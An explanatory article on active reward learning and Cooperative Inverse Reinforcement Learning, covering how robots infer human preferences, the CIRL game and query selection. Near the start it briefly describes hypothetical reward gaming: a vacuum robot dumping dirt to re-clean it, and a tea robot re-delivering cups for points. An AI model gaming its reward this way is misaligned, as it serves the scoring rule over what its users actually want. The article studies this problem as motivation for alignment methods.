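# Active reward learning and the model of the human as a cooperative partner

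## Why a robot has to ask, and the terms needed to describe it

Active reward learning is the study of how a robot can find out what a person wants by asking. The robot starts with a task and some uncertainty about what its user wants. It asks the user a question, uses the answer to revise its estimate, and then either acts or asks again. The work draws on both robotics and machine learning. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) tried such methods on simulated driving, home robots and lower-body exoskeletons.

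A household robot has to carry a cup of tea across a kitchen. The direct route passes close behind an occupied chair, while a detour around the table takes longer but keeps the robot well clear of everyone. The better route depends on how the user weighs speed against distance from people. Only the user has that information, and the robot can't get it by observing the kitchen, however good its cameras are.

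### The trouble with writing the goal down

A programmer could try to settle the matter in advance with a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it serves what the person wants. The robot can then look for the policy (the way of choosing an action in each situation) that scores highest, either by planning or by the trial and error of reinforcement learning. The result can only be as good as the rule. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that rule is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, repeatedly. The programmer wanted a clean floor, but the rule rewards the act of cleaning, which requires dirt. A rule that gives one point for every cup of tea delivered has the same flaw, since the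 robot could take the cup back and deliver it again.

Someone who spots a fault like this can patch it. It is harder when specialists have tried for years and the rule is still poor, as with grasping. Roboticists have devised many measures of how stable a grip is, yet *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that grasps based on these measures do worse than grasps a robot learns from a person guiding its arm by hand. In swarm robotics, the designer may not even know where to start. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) explains that the target behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole, and nobody knows what reward each robot should get. With the cup robot, the difficulty is that users differ, so no single rule set at the factory would suit them all.

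### Trajectories, features and weights

To say what the robot is missing, it helps to split the reward function into a part that the designer can supply and a part that only the user knows. A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete course of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as its speed or its distance from the nearest person. The usual assumption is that reward is a weighted sum of features:

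R(ξ) = θ · φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for the trajectory, each added up over all the states it passes through, and θ is the list of weights, one for each feature, called the reward parameters. The dot means multiplying each feature value by its weight and adding the results. The user knows the reward parameters, at least well enough to act on them, but the robot does not.

Suppose the direct route scores 3 for speed and 1 for distance from people, while the detour scores 2 and 3. A hurried user might have θ = (3, 1), and a cautious user might have θ = (1, 2).

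| Route | Speed | Distance | Reward, hurried user | Reward, cautious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Detour | 2 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

The hurried user prefers the direct route by 1 and the cautious user prefers the detour by 3. With the features fixed, the robot only has to learn two numbers to learn what the user wants, which is why the linear form is so popular in a field where every data point takes up somebody's time. But if nobody has listed spilled tea as a feature, no value of θ can express a dislike of it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) takes the features as given, as does most of the work it builds on.

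### What watching leaves open

The robot might be able to work out θ without asking anyone. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal for that reward. The robot watches its user carry cups and looks for the weights under which those movements earn the most reward, or close to it.

Too many weights are consistent with the behaviour the robot sees. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Cui and Niekum, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, mention the extreme case of a reward that is zero in every state. Every behaviour is optimal under that reward, so it fits anything the robot might see.

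Suppose the robot watches the user in the kitchen for a week in which the user is home alone and always takes the direct route. This doesn't show how much weight the user gives to keeping clear of other people, because with nobody to avoid, someone who cared a great deal about it would take the same route as someone who didn't care at all. A second week like the first would add nothing. With a single query, the robot can test that weight directly by showing the user both routes past an occupied chair and asking which is better.

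Questions do not remove every ambiguity, though. Lopes and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from never having seen what the demonstrator does in certain states, and further questions about those states can reduce it. The second would remain even if the robot knew the demonstrator's whole policy. Scale is a harmless example of the second kind, since a user with θ = (6, 2) ranks all routes exactly as a user with θ = (3, 1) does.

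Demonstrations can also mislead. Bıyık and colleagues note that robot arms with many joints are hard to operate, so a clumsy demonstration may reflect the controls more than the user's wishes. They also cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. Even a perfect record of such a person's driving would teach the car the wrong reward.

### Beliefs and imperfect answers

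Since the robot will rarely be certain of θ, it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over all the values that θ might have. Each answer changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ P(answer | θ) × old belief in θ

For each candidate θ, the robot multiplies the probability it gave that candidate before by the probability that a user with that θ would give this answer. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 (the sign ∝ stands for this rescaling). Candidates that made the answer likely become more probable relative to those that made it unlikely. The robot learns from a demonstration in the same way, with the demonstrated trajectory in place of the answer.

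The rule needs a model of the person, something that supplies P(answer | θ). The simplest choice would be a user who always picks the option with the higher reward. One slip of attention would then eliminate the true θ for good. Researchers mostly use a model of noisily rational choice instead, in which people usually pick the better option and err more often the closer the options are. The technical name is Boltzmann rationality. For two trajectories it has the form

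P(user picks ξ₁) = exp(β R(ξ₁)) / [exp(β R(ξ₁)) + exp(β R(ξ₂))]

and only the difference between the two rewards matters. The number β sets how reliable the person is: at β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the errors die out. With β = 1, a reward difference of 1 gives the better option 73% of choices, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

These are the two differences in the kitchen example. The robot starts at even odds between the hurried and the cautious user, shows both routes, and the user picks the detour. A cautious user would do so 95% of the time and a hurried one 27% of the time, so the probability that the user is cautious rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27), or 78%. If the user had picked the direct route, the probability that the user is hurried would have risen to 94%, because a cautious user would choose that route only 5% of the time. The same question can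 give strong or fairly weak evidence, depending on the reply.

If the robot repeats the question and hears "detour" again, the formula raises the robot's belief that the user is cautious to 93%. This treats the second answer as independent of the first, which is doubtful, since most people asked the same question twice will repeat themselves. Bıyık and colleagues similarly assume that a person giving a new demonstration does not have earlier ones in mind.

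The choice model also shows which questions are not worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that knows only that its user wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. A naive rule would halve the range by asking whether the user prefers 24.9 or 25.1. Another robot might be able to answer, but the two speeds feel identical to a person. Their rewards differ by almost nothing, so the reply is nearly random whatever θ is. The information gain, which is the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about θ from one answer, is then close to zero. Even a good comparison between two options yields at most one bit, so a robot should ask few bad ones.

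Noise in a demonstrator's choices can also help a robot learn the reward function. A demonstrator who errs more often between near-equal options reveals, over many choices, how all the actions rank, whereas one who never errs reveals only which is best. Lopes and colleagues observe that this extra information narrows down the reward function further than perfect demonstrations would. The benefit depends on errors that follow the model. Bıyık and colleagues cite experiments in which people facing risky choices were consistently too cautious or too bold, and a robot that treats a consistent bias as random noise will learn the wrong weights.

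### Acting while part of the situation is hidden

The standard framework for deciding how to act on a belief is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the robot sees the current state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with some known probability. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In a POMDP, part of the state is hidden, so the robot acts on its belief about that part and updates the belief as observations come in. The cup robot, for example, can see the kitchen but not θ. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a closely related case in which each goal the person might have corresponds to a fully visible decision problem, and the assistant doesn't know which of these problems it is in. The POMDP framework lets the robot compare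 asking and acting by their expected reward. Asking a question takes time and doesn't move the tea, but the answer can change which route the robot takes afterwards. Under a good policy, the robot asks when the expected improvement is worth the delay.

### The first robots that asked

Lopes and colleagues presented their 2009 algorithm as, to their knowledge, the first use of active learning in IRL. Their robot asks an expert which action to take in the state where it is most uncertain what the expert would do. They tested it only in simulation. On a 15 × 15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, it needed about a third as many samples as random questioning to reach the same error. On a 10 × 10 grid where every square had its own unrelated reward, choosing the questions brought no apparent advantage. This difference makes sense because an answer about one square is more useful when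 it also gives information about others, and shared features are one way to make that possible.

Akrour and colleagues' 2012 method does not need an expert who can perform the task. The robot shows a new behaviour, and the expert says only whether it beats the best one so far. To choose what to show next, the robot estimates, over all the weights consistent with past answers, how good the better of the new behaviour and the current best is likely to be. The aim is to find a competent policy, and accurate weights are a means to that. The method was tested on two standard problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, and caught up with IRL after 15 rounds. IRL took only two rounds on the cancer problem and about seven on the car problem, but it started with an expert demonstration. In both problems a programmed rule stood in for the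 expert, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when a real person makes mistakes.

Two years later, Daniel and colleagues had people give numerical ratings instead, because a ranking of two behaviours conveys a single bit and people can convey more. Their robot practises on its own and scores most attempts with a learned model of the ratings. It asks the human for a rating only when the model's uncertainty is large compared with the noise in the ratings. In a test on a real robot, the reward function learned for grasping a box also worked for learning to grasp a pestle.

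A separate line of work began with the problem of assisting a person. Fern and colleagues described the helper's task in a conference paper as a POMDP with the person's goal as the hidden state, and later developed this into the hidden-goal Markov decision process in a 2014 article. The assistant infers the goal from what the person does, without having to ask. In one application, it predicts which folder a computer user is heading for and offers shortcuts. The person in this model follows a fixed policy, much like part of the environment, and has no reason to make the goal easier to guess. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the human a second player in Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning (CIRL), a game in which the human gains when the robot learns.

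## Modelling the human as wanting the robot to succeed

People use a robot because they want something from it. The user in the kitchen wants tea carried in a way that suits them, so they do better when the robot pursues that goal than when it pursues a mistaken guess at it. The robot acts on its belief about θ and revises that belief based on what the user does. Each of the user's actions therefore changes both the kitchen and how the robot will behave later. A rational user weighs both effects, and will sometimes choose an action that is slightly worse for the current task because the robot will learn more from it.

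Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw this conclusion in a remark after their definition of CIRL. The players share one reward function, and this "incentivizes the human to teach and the robot to learn", although neither has teaching or learning as an objective. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, write that the human "will have an incentive to behave informatively so that R becomes more helpful", where R is the robot. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote both papers, complained at about the same time that programmers make robots "treat people like any other part of the world". Clark (2017), in *The Future of AI Needs To Have More People in It*, quotes her example of autonomous cars, which treat pedestrians, rolling balls and windblown plastic bags all as moving obstacles.

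How much the user gains by teaching depends on what the robot still has to learn and how long it will be around. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines someone using a coffee robot for the first time. They can name the drink they want today, or they can spend five minutes at an interface describing the kinds of coffee they like. The five minutes are wasted if only today's cup counts, but probably worthwhile if the robot will make coffee every morning for a year. If the robot already knows the person's tastes, explaining them again gains nothing, however long the robot stays.

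### What the argument requires of the person

A user who dislikes the robot still has reason to correct it, because even someone who resents having the machine in the kitchen wants the tea to arrive without a collision. The user can also be a bad teacher, since the argument is about what a person has reason to do, and a bad teacher has as much reason to try as a good one. How well people teach in practice is an empirical question that we can't settle by analysing the game.

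Someone who could never plan a lesson can still decide how carefully to answer. Hadfield-Menell models this with a person who tells the robot which action to take and makes errors at a rate set by β, the reliability parameter of noisily rational choice. A careful person reveals more about θ with each instruction, but being careful takes attention and effort. A careless person teaches the robot more slowly but benefits more from it in the long run, because it has more mistakes to correct.

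The argument needs a person who knows what they want (people often don't), realises that the robot is learning from them, and benefits from what it does afterwards. A paid labeller may not meet the last condition. Suppose a company pays someone a fixed fee per answer to compare trajectories for a robot that will work in other people's kitchens. The labeller earns more by answering quickly than by giving the most informative answers. A conscientious labeller may still try to be informative, but not because they share the robot's reward. The company could tie the fee to quality checks, which would give the labeller a reason to satisfy the checks.

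A human competing with a robot has a reason to mislead it. For example, when a driver and an autonomous car want the same gap in traffic, the driver benefits if the car predicts that the driver will never give way. The car can still learn from the driver's behaviour, but it would be a mistake to assume that the driver is trying to help it.

The argument also fails when the robot works for someone other than its user. Hadfield-Menell discusses recommendation systems that optimise engagement and have drawn criticism for promoting polarising or addictive content. A user who shows such a system what holds their attention may get more of it, whether or not they want it. They therefore have some reason to hide their tastes, even though they want the system to work well for them.

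### Expert, environment or player

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats the person as an expert acting alone. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* (2018) identifies two assumptions behind this: the robot only watches, and the human behaves as if no robot needed to learn anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that simply making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach someone else to make it. A sensible teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare supplies are, and say what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heating plate. The learner might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under supervision. A model in which the person just makes coffee as well as they can leaves out both the teacher's explanations and the learner's questions and practice.

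"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" mentions a second, simpler problem with IRL. IRL recovers the human's reward function, and if the human wants coffee, a robot that adopted this function as its own would want coffee for itself. CIRL avoids this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward. What the robot learns about θ helps it pursue that objective but doesn't change it.

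Fern and colleagues' assistant already has the right objective and acts alongside the person. But their model treats the person as part of the environment, so the person's actions can depend only on their goal and the state of the world. The model can't represent a user who explains things to a robot only until it understands, because that user's behaviour depends on what the robot believes.

Counting the robot's belief as part of the state does not repair the model, because how the robot updates its belief depends on how it expects the human to behave, and the human's behaviour depends on how the robot updates. Neither can be worked out first, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the human a player and solve for the human's policy together with the robot's.

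Suppose the user is alone in the kitchen with the robot and carries a cup around an empty chair while the robot watches. If the robot has the expert model, it can only conclude that the user prefers the longer route or has made an error. If it has the player model, it can better explain the detour as the user showing it what to do when someone is sitting there.

CIRL also differs from the theory of optimal teaching, in which learning is the goal and the teacher chooses the examples that train a learner most efficiently. In CIRL, the human teaches only to the extent that it helps the robot earn more reward, and has no reason to clear up uncertainty that won't affect what the robot does. In 2012, Cakmak and Lopes proposed a method in which a teacher picks the starting positions for demonstrations to make the learner as certain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues classify this method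 as a greedy approximation to the human's policy in CIRL.

### Why the robot is unlike an employee

The 2016 definition calls the human the principal and the robot the agent. These terms come from economics. In the standard example, the principal is an employer who sets incentives so that the agent, an employee, will maximise the employer's profit. The employee has their own desires, so the incentives are necessary, and they can misfire. Steven Kerr's 1975 paper "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" is about this problem. For example, a university that rewards good grades while hoping for knowledge may get organised cheating.

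Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment has a different source in AI than in employment. An employee who knows exactly what the employer wants may still prefer to do something else. A robot has no such preference unless someone has programmed it in, so if its designers could write down the correct reward function, they could install it. On this account, all of the misalignment comes from the robot's ignorance of θ. CIRL also gives the private information to the principal, who gains by sharing it, whereas employees often know things they would rather their employer didn't, such as how hard they are working.

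*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* describes "agency rents" as economists' measure of the principal's loss from the agency problem. The CIRL robot keeps nothing for itself, so the human's loss is instead regret, the reward lost compared with acting on full knowledge of θ. This contrast assumes that designers can give a robot the objective of serving the human. If a robot has some other objective, through bad design or because its owner profits from it, the employment model fits better.

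Economics can still help with the problem of ignorance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on the study of contracts that, like reward functions, fail to cover every situation. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the principal-agent framework to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. CIRL is defined with one human who has one reward function, so "for whom" is already settled. It does not cover a household in which one person wants the tea quickly and another wants the robot to keep its distance. The 2016 paper mentions groups of people with competing objectives as an interesting extension.

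### The game, element by element

A CIRL game is a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs, and the following elements define it.

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Positions of the cup, the robot, the furniture and the people |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to the human and to the robot | The user can carry a cup or point, and the robot can move or wait |
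| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions | A full cup spills more often if the robot moves fast |
| Θ | The set of possible reward parameters | All possible weights on speed and distance |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward that both players receive in a step | The weighted sum of features under the user's true weights |
| P₀ | The probability of each combination of starting state and θ | How common hurried and cautious users are |
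| γ | A discount factor from 0 to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards | Tea now is worth more than tea later |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. In each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Then both receive the reward and see each other's action, and the next state is drawn from T.

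The robot's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, and the human's policy can depend on these and on θ. The robot's policy can't depend on rewards, because if the robot could see them, it could often infer θ without any help from the human.

An optimal policy pair has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Since the players always receive the same reward, a pair that is best for one is best for the other. Players with conflicting interests generally have no such common optimum.

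The older models are special cases. If θ stands for a goal state and the human's policy is fixed, this is Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal problem. If the human acts as an expert would when working alone, the robot's best response (the policy that earns the most reward given that fixed human policy) is to run IRL and act on the result.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-move game to show that the expert model can undermine itself. The human makes office supplies while the robot watches, and then the robot makes them alone. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and all values are equally likely at the start. The human can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

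When the robot moves, it will learn nothing further, so it only has to maximise expected reward under its current belief. The reward from each action is linear in θ, so its expected value equals its value at the mean of the belief, m. 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever m is, and 90 paperclips are worth 90m. The mixed batch is best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

Now suppose the robot assumes the human is an expert acting alone. Such a person makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. When it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

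A human with θ = 0.49 who knows how the robot will respond has these options:

| Human makes | Human's output is worth | Robot makes | Robot's output is worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The expert move is to make two staples. But the human is almost indifferent between the two products, so 100 mixed items are worth more to them than 90 staples. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 in reward now so that the robot earns 50 instead of 45.9.

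The same reasoning fixes the point at which a human should switch. Counting both moves, the choice is between 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. The first is worth 92(1 − θ) and the second is always worth 51, so the human is indifferent when

92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

By symmetry, the other switch is at 51/92, or about 0.554. The human should make one of each whenever θ is between these two values, whereas the expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

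The robot has no reason to change its responses once it knows that the human behaves like this. If the human makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still its best response. If the human makes one of each, the mean is still 0.5, so the robot's response there doesn't change either. Each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. The expert's policy is not part of this equilibrium, because a robot that expects expert behaviour gives the human a reason to behave differently.

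The example proves only that such games exist, and in this one the average benefit is tiny. About 11% of users have a θ between the two switching points. Averaged over all users, the total reward rises from 69 to about 69.27. A robot that knew θ from the start would bring the average to 69.28, so there was little more to gain. For most users, the expert demonstration already gives the robot all the information it needs, because the robot has only three options. Teaching should help more when the robot has more options and the demonstration leaves more of them open.

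### Why the robot's belief is enough

Computing an optimal pair looks very hard. As Fisac and colleagues explain, the robot needs a belief about the human's goal, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about that, and so on without end. The general version of the problem, in which several players share a reward and each may see things the others don't, is a decentralised POMDP. It is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the problem's size.

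CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start. After that, both players see the same things, so a human who knows how the robot updates its beliefs can calculate exactly what those beliefs are, which ends the regress of beliefs about beliefs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this, along with a technique from Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, to turn the game into a problem for a single decision-maker. The decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees the states and both players' actions but doesn't know θ. In each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a decision rule, which lists one action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for their own θ. In the office-supply game, the rule would prescribe two staples for θ below 41/92, two paperclips for θ above 51/92, and one of each in between.

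The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state. The number of possible states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies by issuing matching instructions, and the players can carry out any coordinator plan by working out what the instructions would have been. The best plan for the coordinator therefore gives an optimal policy pair for the game.

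The robot therefore needs to remember very little. Any POMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current belief. The coordinator has the same information as the robot, so they have the same belief about θ. This means there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief, and the human's actions depend on the state, the robot's belief and θ. The kitchen robot can forget every gesture the user made last week, provided that it updated its belief correctly at the time. The environment model leaves out the human's dependence on the robot's belief.

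The reduced problem is still hard. Fisac and colleagues point out that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and the coordinator has a huge number of options at each step because it chooses a whole list of actions for the human. With three actions for each player and only eleven possible values of θ, there are 3¹¹ = 177,147 lists. Each list can be combined with any of the three robot actions, which gives 531,441 options. Later algorithms avoid going through all the lists.

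### An agreement that nobody has made

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are explicit that the coordinator is hypothetical, so no real user has received a decision rule from one. An optimal policy pair is the best that the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, and the paper distinguishes computing such a pair from solving the game. A designer can install the robot's half of the pair, but users have their own habits and may not follow the other half.

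The difficulty is sharpest when several conventions would work equally well. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The obvious convention is that the blue button requests the blue object. But if the robot takes the blue button as a request for the red object, a human who knows this will press blue to get red, and the robot's interpretation will be correct. Both conventions are equilibria, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the obvious one. People tend to settle on the option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point, but an algorithm that only searches for an equilibrium does not account for what stands out to people.

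The office-supply game also has a perverse equilibrium, in which the robot reads two staples as a request for paperclips and two paperclips as a request for staples. A human with θ = 0.9 who knows this will make two staples, worth 0.2, and the robot will then make 90 paperclips, worth 81. The total of 81.2 is only slightly below the 82.8 that the natural convention yields. But if the players follow different conventions, so that the same human makes two paperclips to request paperclips and the robot reads them as a request for staples, the robot makes 90 staples and the total falls to 10.8.

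Players can also get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse than another one. Hadfield-Menell constructs a case in which a human demonstrates routes in a place where the robot can learn nothing about lava directly, and the robot later has to choose between an area with lava and one without. The human is equally likely to be one of two types, which differ only in that one likes lava exactly as much as the other dislikes it. Several demonstration routes are equally good for both types. If the human picks among these at random, the robot learns nothing from the choice of route and may as well choose an area at random. If the robot ignores the choice of route, the human has no reason to prefer one of these routes to another. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If they had agreed beforehand that one route means "lava" and another means "no lava", the robot would choose the right area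 every time, and the demonstration would be just as good for the human.

One response is to let one player commit first. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the robot announces its policy at the start of each episode and the human responds to it. In their example, the human tries to reach a target in a maze and the robot can unlock doors. By deciding which doors to open, the robot in effect chooses the maze. It doesn't know where the target is, but it sees which path the human takes, and in the next episode it can open different doors to learn more about the target's location.

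This human doesn't need to have an agreement with the robot or intend to teach it, and may make errors that follow the noisily rational model. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove results for humans who respond optimally. In their simulations on mazes and randomly generated problems, the robot estimated the reward function much better than standard IRL did. The robot learns efficiently when its choices greatly affect what the human can do. However, the method requires the human to know the robot's policy before acting. This may be harder with a robot arm than with a robot that opens doors, since an open door is easy to see.

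### What instructive demonstrations gain on a grid

The experiment in the 2016 paper also fixes the robot's strategy and lets the human respond to it. A human steers a robot around a two-dimensional grid for the first half of the available time, and then the robot takes over and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The robot learns from the human's steering with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes the demonstrator is an expert who makes some random errors. The reward on each square is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each of which is strongest at one point on the grid and fades with distance. Both players know where these points are, but only the human knows the weights, which can be positive or negative.

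Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of demonstrating. The expert collects as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The instructive demonstrator takes into account what the robot will conclude. Working out the exact best response would have been too expensive, so they used an approximation. An IRL robot of this kind ends up imitating the feature totals that it observed. The instructive demonstrator therefore first computes φ_θ, the average feature totals that the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, and then picks the trajectory ξ that maximises

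θ · φ(ξ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(ξ)‖²

The first term is the reward collected along the way, and the second penalizes showing the robot feature totals that differ from the target. The number η sets the balance between earning reward and teaching the robot, and the researchers tuned it before the game began.

On a map with two good areas, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the best spot is and hardly anything else. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas, which gives the robot a much more accurate estimate of the whole map.

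The researchers drew 500 random sets of weights for each number of features and tried both kinds of demonstration on every set. Their main measure was the robot's regret. They also measured how much behaviour under the estimated weights differed from behaviour under the true ones (a KL divergence between the two distributions of trajectories) and how far apart the estimated and true rewards were.

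| | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in behaviour | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Error in the estimated reward | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With 3 features, instructive demonstrations removed 98% of the regret, and with 10 features they removed 73%. The benefit is far larger than in the office-supply game, as one would expect when a robot can go almost anywhere and an expert demonstration shows it only one good place. The 2016 paper calls the gap especially large with 10 features, but Hadfield-Menell's thesis, which adds statistical tests to the same results, finds it larger with 3 and concludes that fewer features make teaching easier. Regret fell by nearly the same absolute amount in both cases, 11.1 with 3 features and 11.8 with 10, so which gap is larger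 depends on whether one measures the absolute or the percentage reduction.

In the last row of the table, with 10 features, the instructive demonstration barely improved the robot's estimate of the reward, but regret fell by almost three quarters. The robot can be wrong about many squares without losing reward, as long as it is right about those that affect where it goes. The result fits the idea that a CIRL human teaches in order to increase reward, and it is a reason to judge a method by regret instead of by the accuracy of its estimates.

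A program played the human in the experiment. It had access to the exact value of θ and the robot's learning algorithm, and could compute the trajectory that suited that algorithm. The figures therefore show how much a very well-informed teacher could gain. The paper also says that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, but this is a prediction from the theory, and the experiment gives no evidence on whether people can do it.

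In the thesis, Hadfield-Menell varied the β that the robot assumed when it interpreted instructive demonstrations, and regret was lowest at a middle value. If the robot assumes that the human acts at random, it learns nothing from any demonstration. If it assumes near-perfect behaviour, many values of θ predict the same trajectory, and the human cannot show which one is true. A robot that allows for moderate noise can tell more of these values apart, so a designer who sets β very high out of confidence in the users makes it harder for them to teach the robot.

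## Choosing the next question

A robot that asks comparison queries has to choose which pair of trajectories to show the user. A thousand trajectories make 499,500 pairs, most of which would teach the robot very little. If two routes through the kitchen differ only in how they round the far corner of the table, the user has to watch both, and the robot still doesn't know how the user weighs speed against distance from people. The robot therefore has to work out before asking which pair is worth the user's time.

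### The query loop

Most methods run the same loop:

1. Draw a sample of candidate values of θ from the current belief.
2. For each possible query, use the choice model to predict how a user with each sampled θ would answer, and turn these predictions into a score.
3. Put the query with the best score to the user.
4. Update the belief with the answer by Bayes' rule.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new belief.

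The robot works with a sample because the exact belief becomes complicated after a few answers. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) drew 100 values with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which moves at random through the possible values of θ and visits each region roughly in proportion to its probability. They also prepared 500,000 queries in advance from random movements, so step 2 searched a fixed list.

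The loop is greedy, meaning that the robot picks each question for the information it expects from the next answer and ignores later questions. Planning further ahead would be better in principle, because a question that reveals little on its own can make a later one much more informative. But a full plan has to specify what to ask after every possible answer. With ten questions and two possible answers to each, the plan contains 1,023 questions, each chosen from the whole list. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly for large problems.

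### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues proposed a score called volume removal in 2017, and it soon became a popular choice. It treats the belief as a volume spread over the possible values of θ. After an answer q, but before the rescaling step of Bayes' rule, the volume that remains is the average of P(q | θ) over the belief. This average is P(q), the probability that the robot gave to the answer beforehand, so the answer removes a volume of 1 − P(q). The score is the average over the possible answers:

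score = Σ P(q) × (1 − P(q)) = 1 − Σ P(q)²

With two options, the score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the robot considers both answers equally likely. This makes sense if the user never makes mistakes, because either answer then rules out half of the candidates.

This score can fail badly when the user makes mistakes. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query with two identical trajectories is a global optimum of the score. A user choosing between two copies of the same movement picks each with a probability of 50%, whatever they want, so either answer halves the probability of every candidate. This removes half of the volume and gives the query the maximum score of 0.5. Rescaling then restores the original probabilities, so the robot learns nothing.

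Two trajectories that differ only slightly come close to the same optimum, so a robot can end up asking whether its user would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

Volume removal had still worked reasonably well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search. The score has many local optima, so a search algorithm can settle on one that may well be an informative query and never find the useless global optimum. If they are right, a better search algorithm could make the robot's questions worse by finding that global optimum.

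### Information gain

The 2019 paper replaced volume removal with information gain, which researchers already used in other kinds of active learning. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a query is the entropy of the belief now, minus the entropy that the robot expects after the answer:

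I = H(θ) − E[H(θ | q)]

E stands for an average. In this form the gain is awkward to compute, because the robot would need a new belief for every possible answer to every possible query. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. It implies that P(θ | q) / P(θ) = P(q | θ) / P(q), and so

I = E[log₂ P(θ | q) − log₂ P(θ)]

 = E[log₂ P(q | θ) − log₂ P(q)]

 = H(q) − E[H(q | θ)]

H(q) is the robot's uncertainty about which answer it will get. H(q | θ) is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's wishes, θ, so it reflects how hard the person finds the choice. It is high when someone with those wishes would find the two options about equally good. The best query is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. The robot can compute both terms from its samples and the choice model, with about as much computation as volume removal requires.

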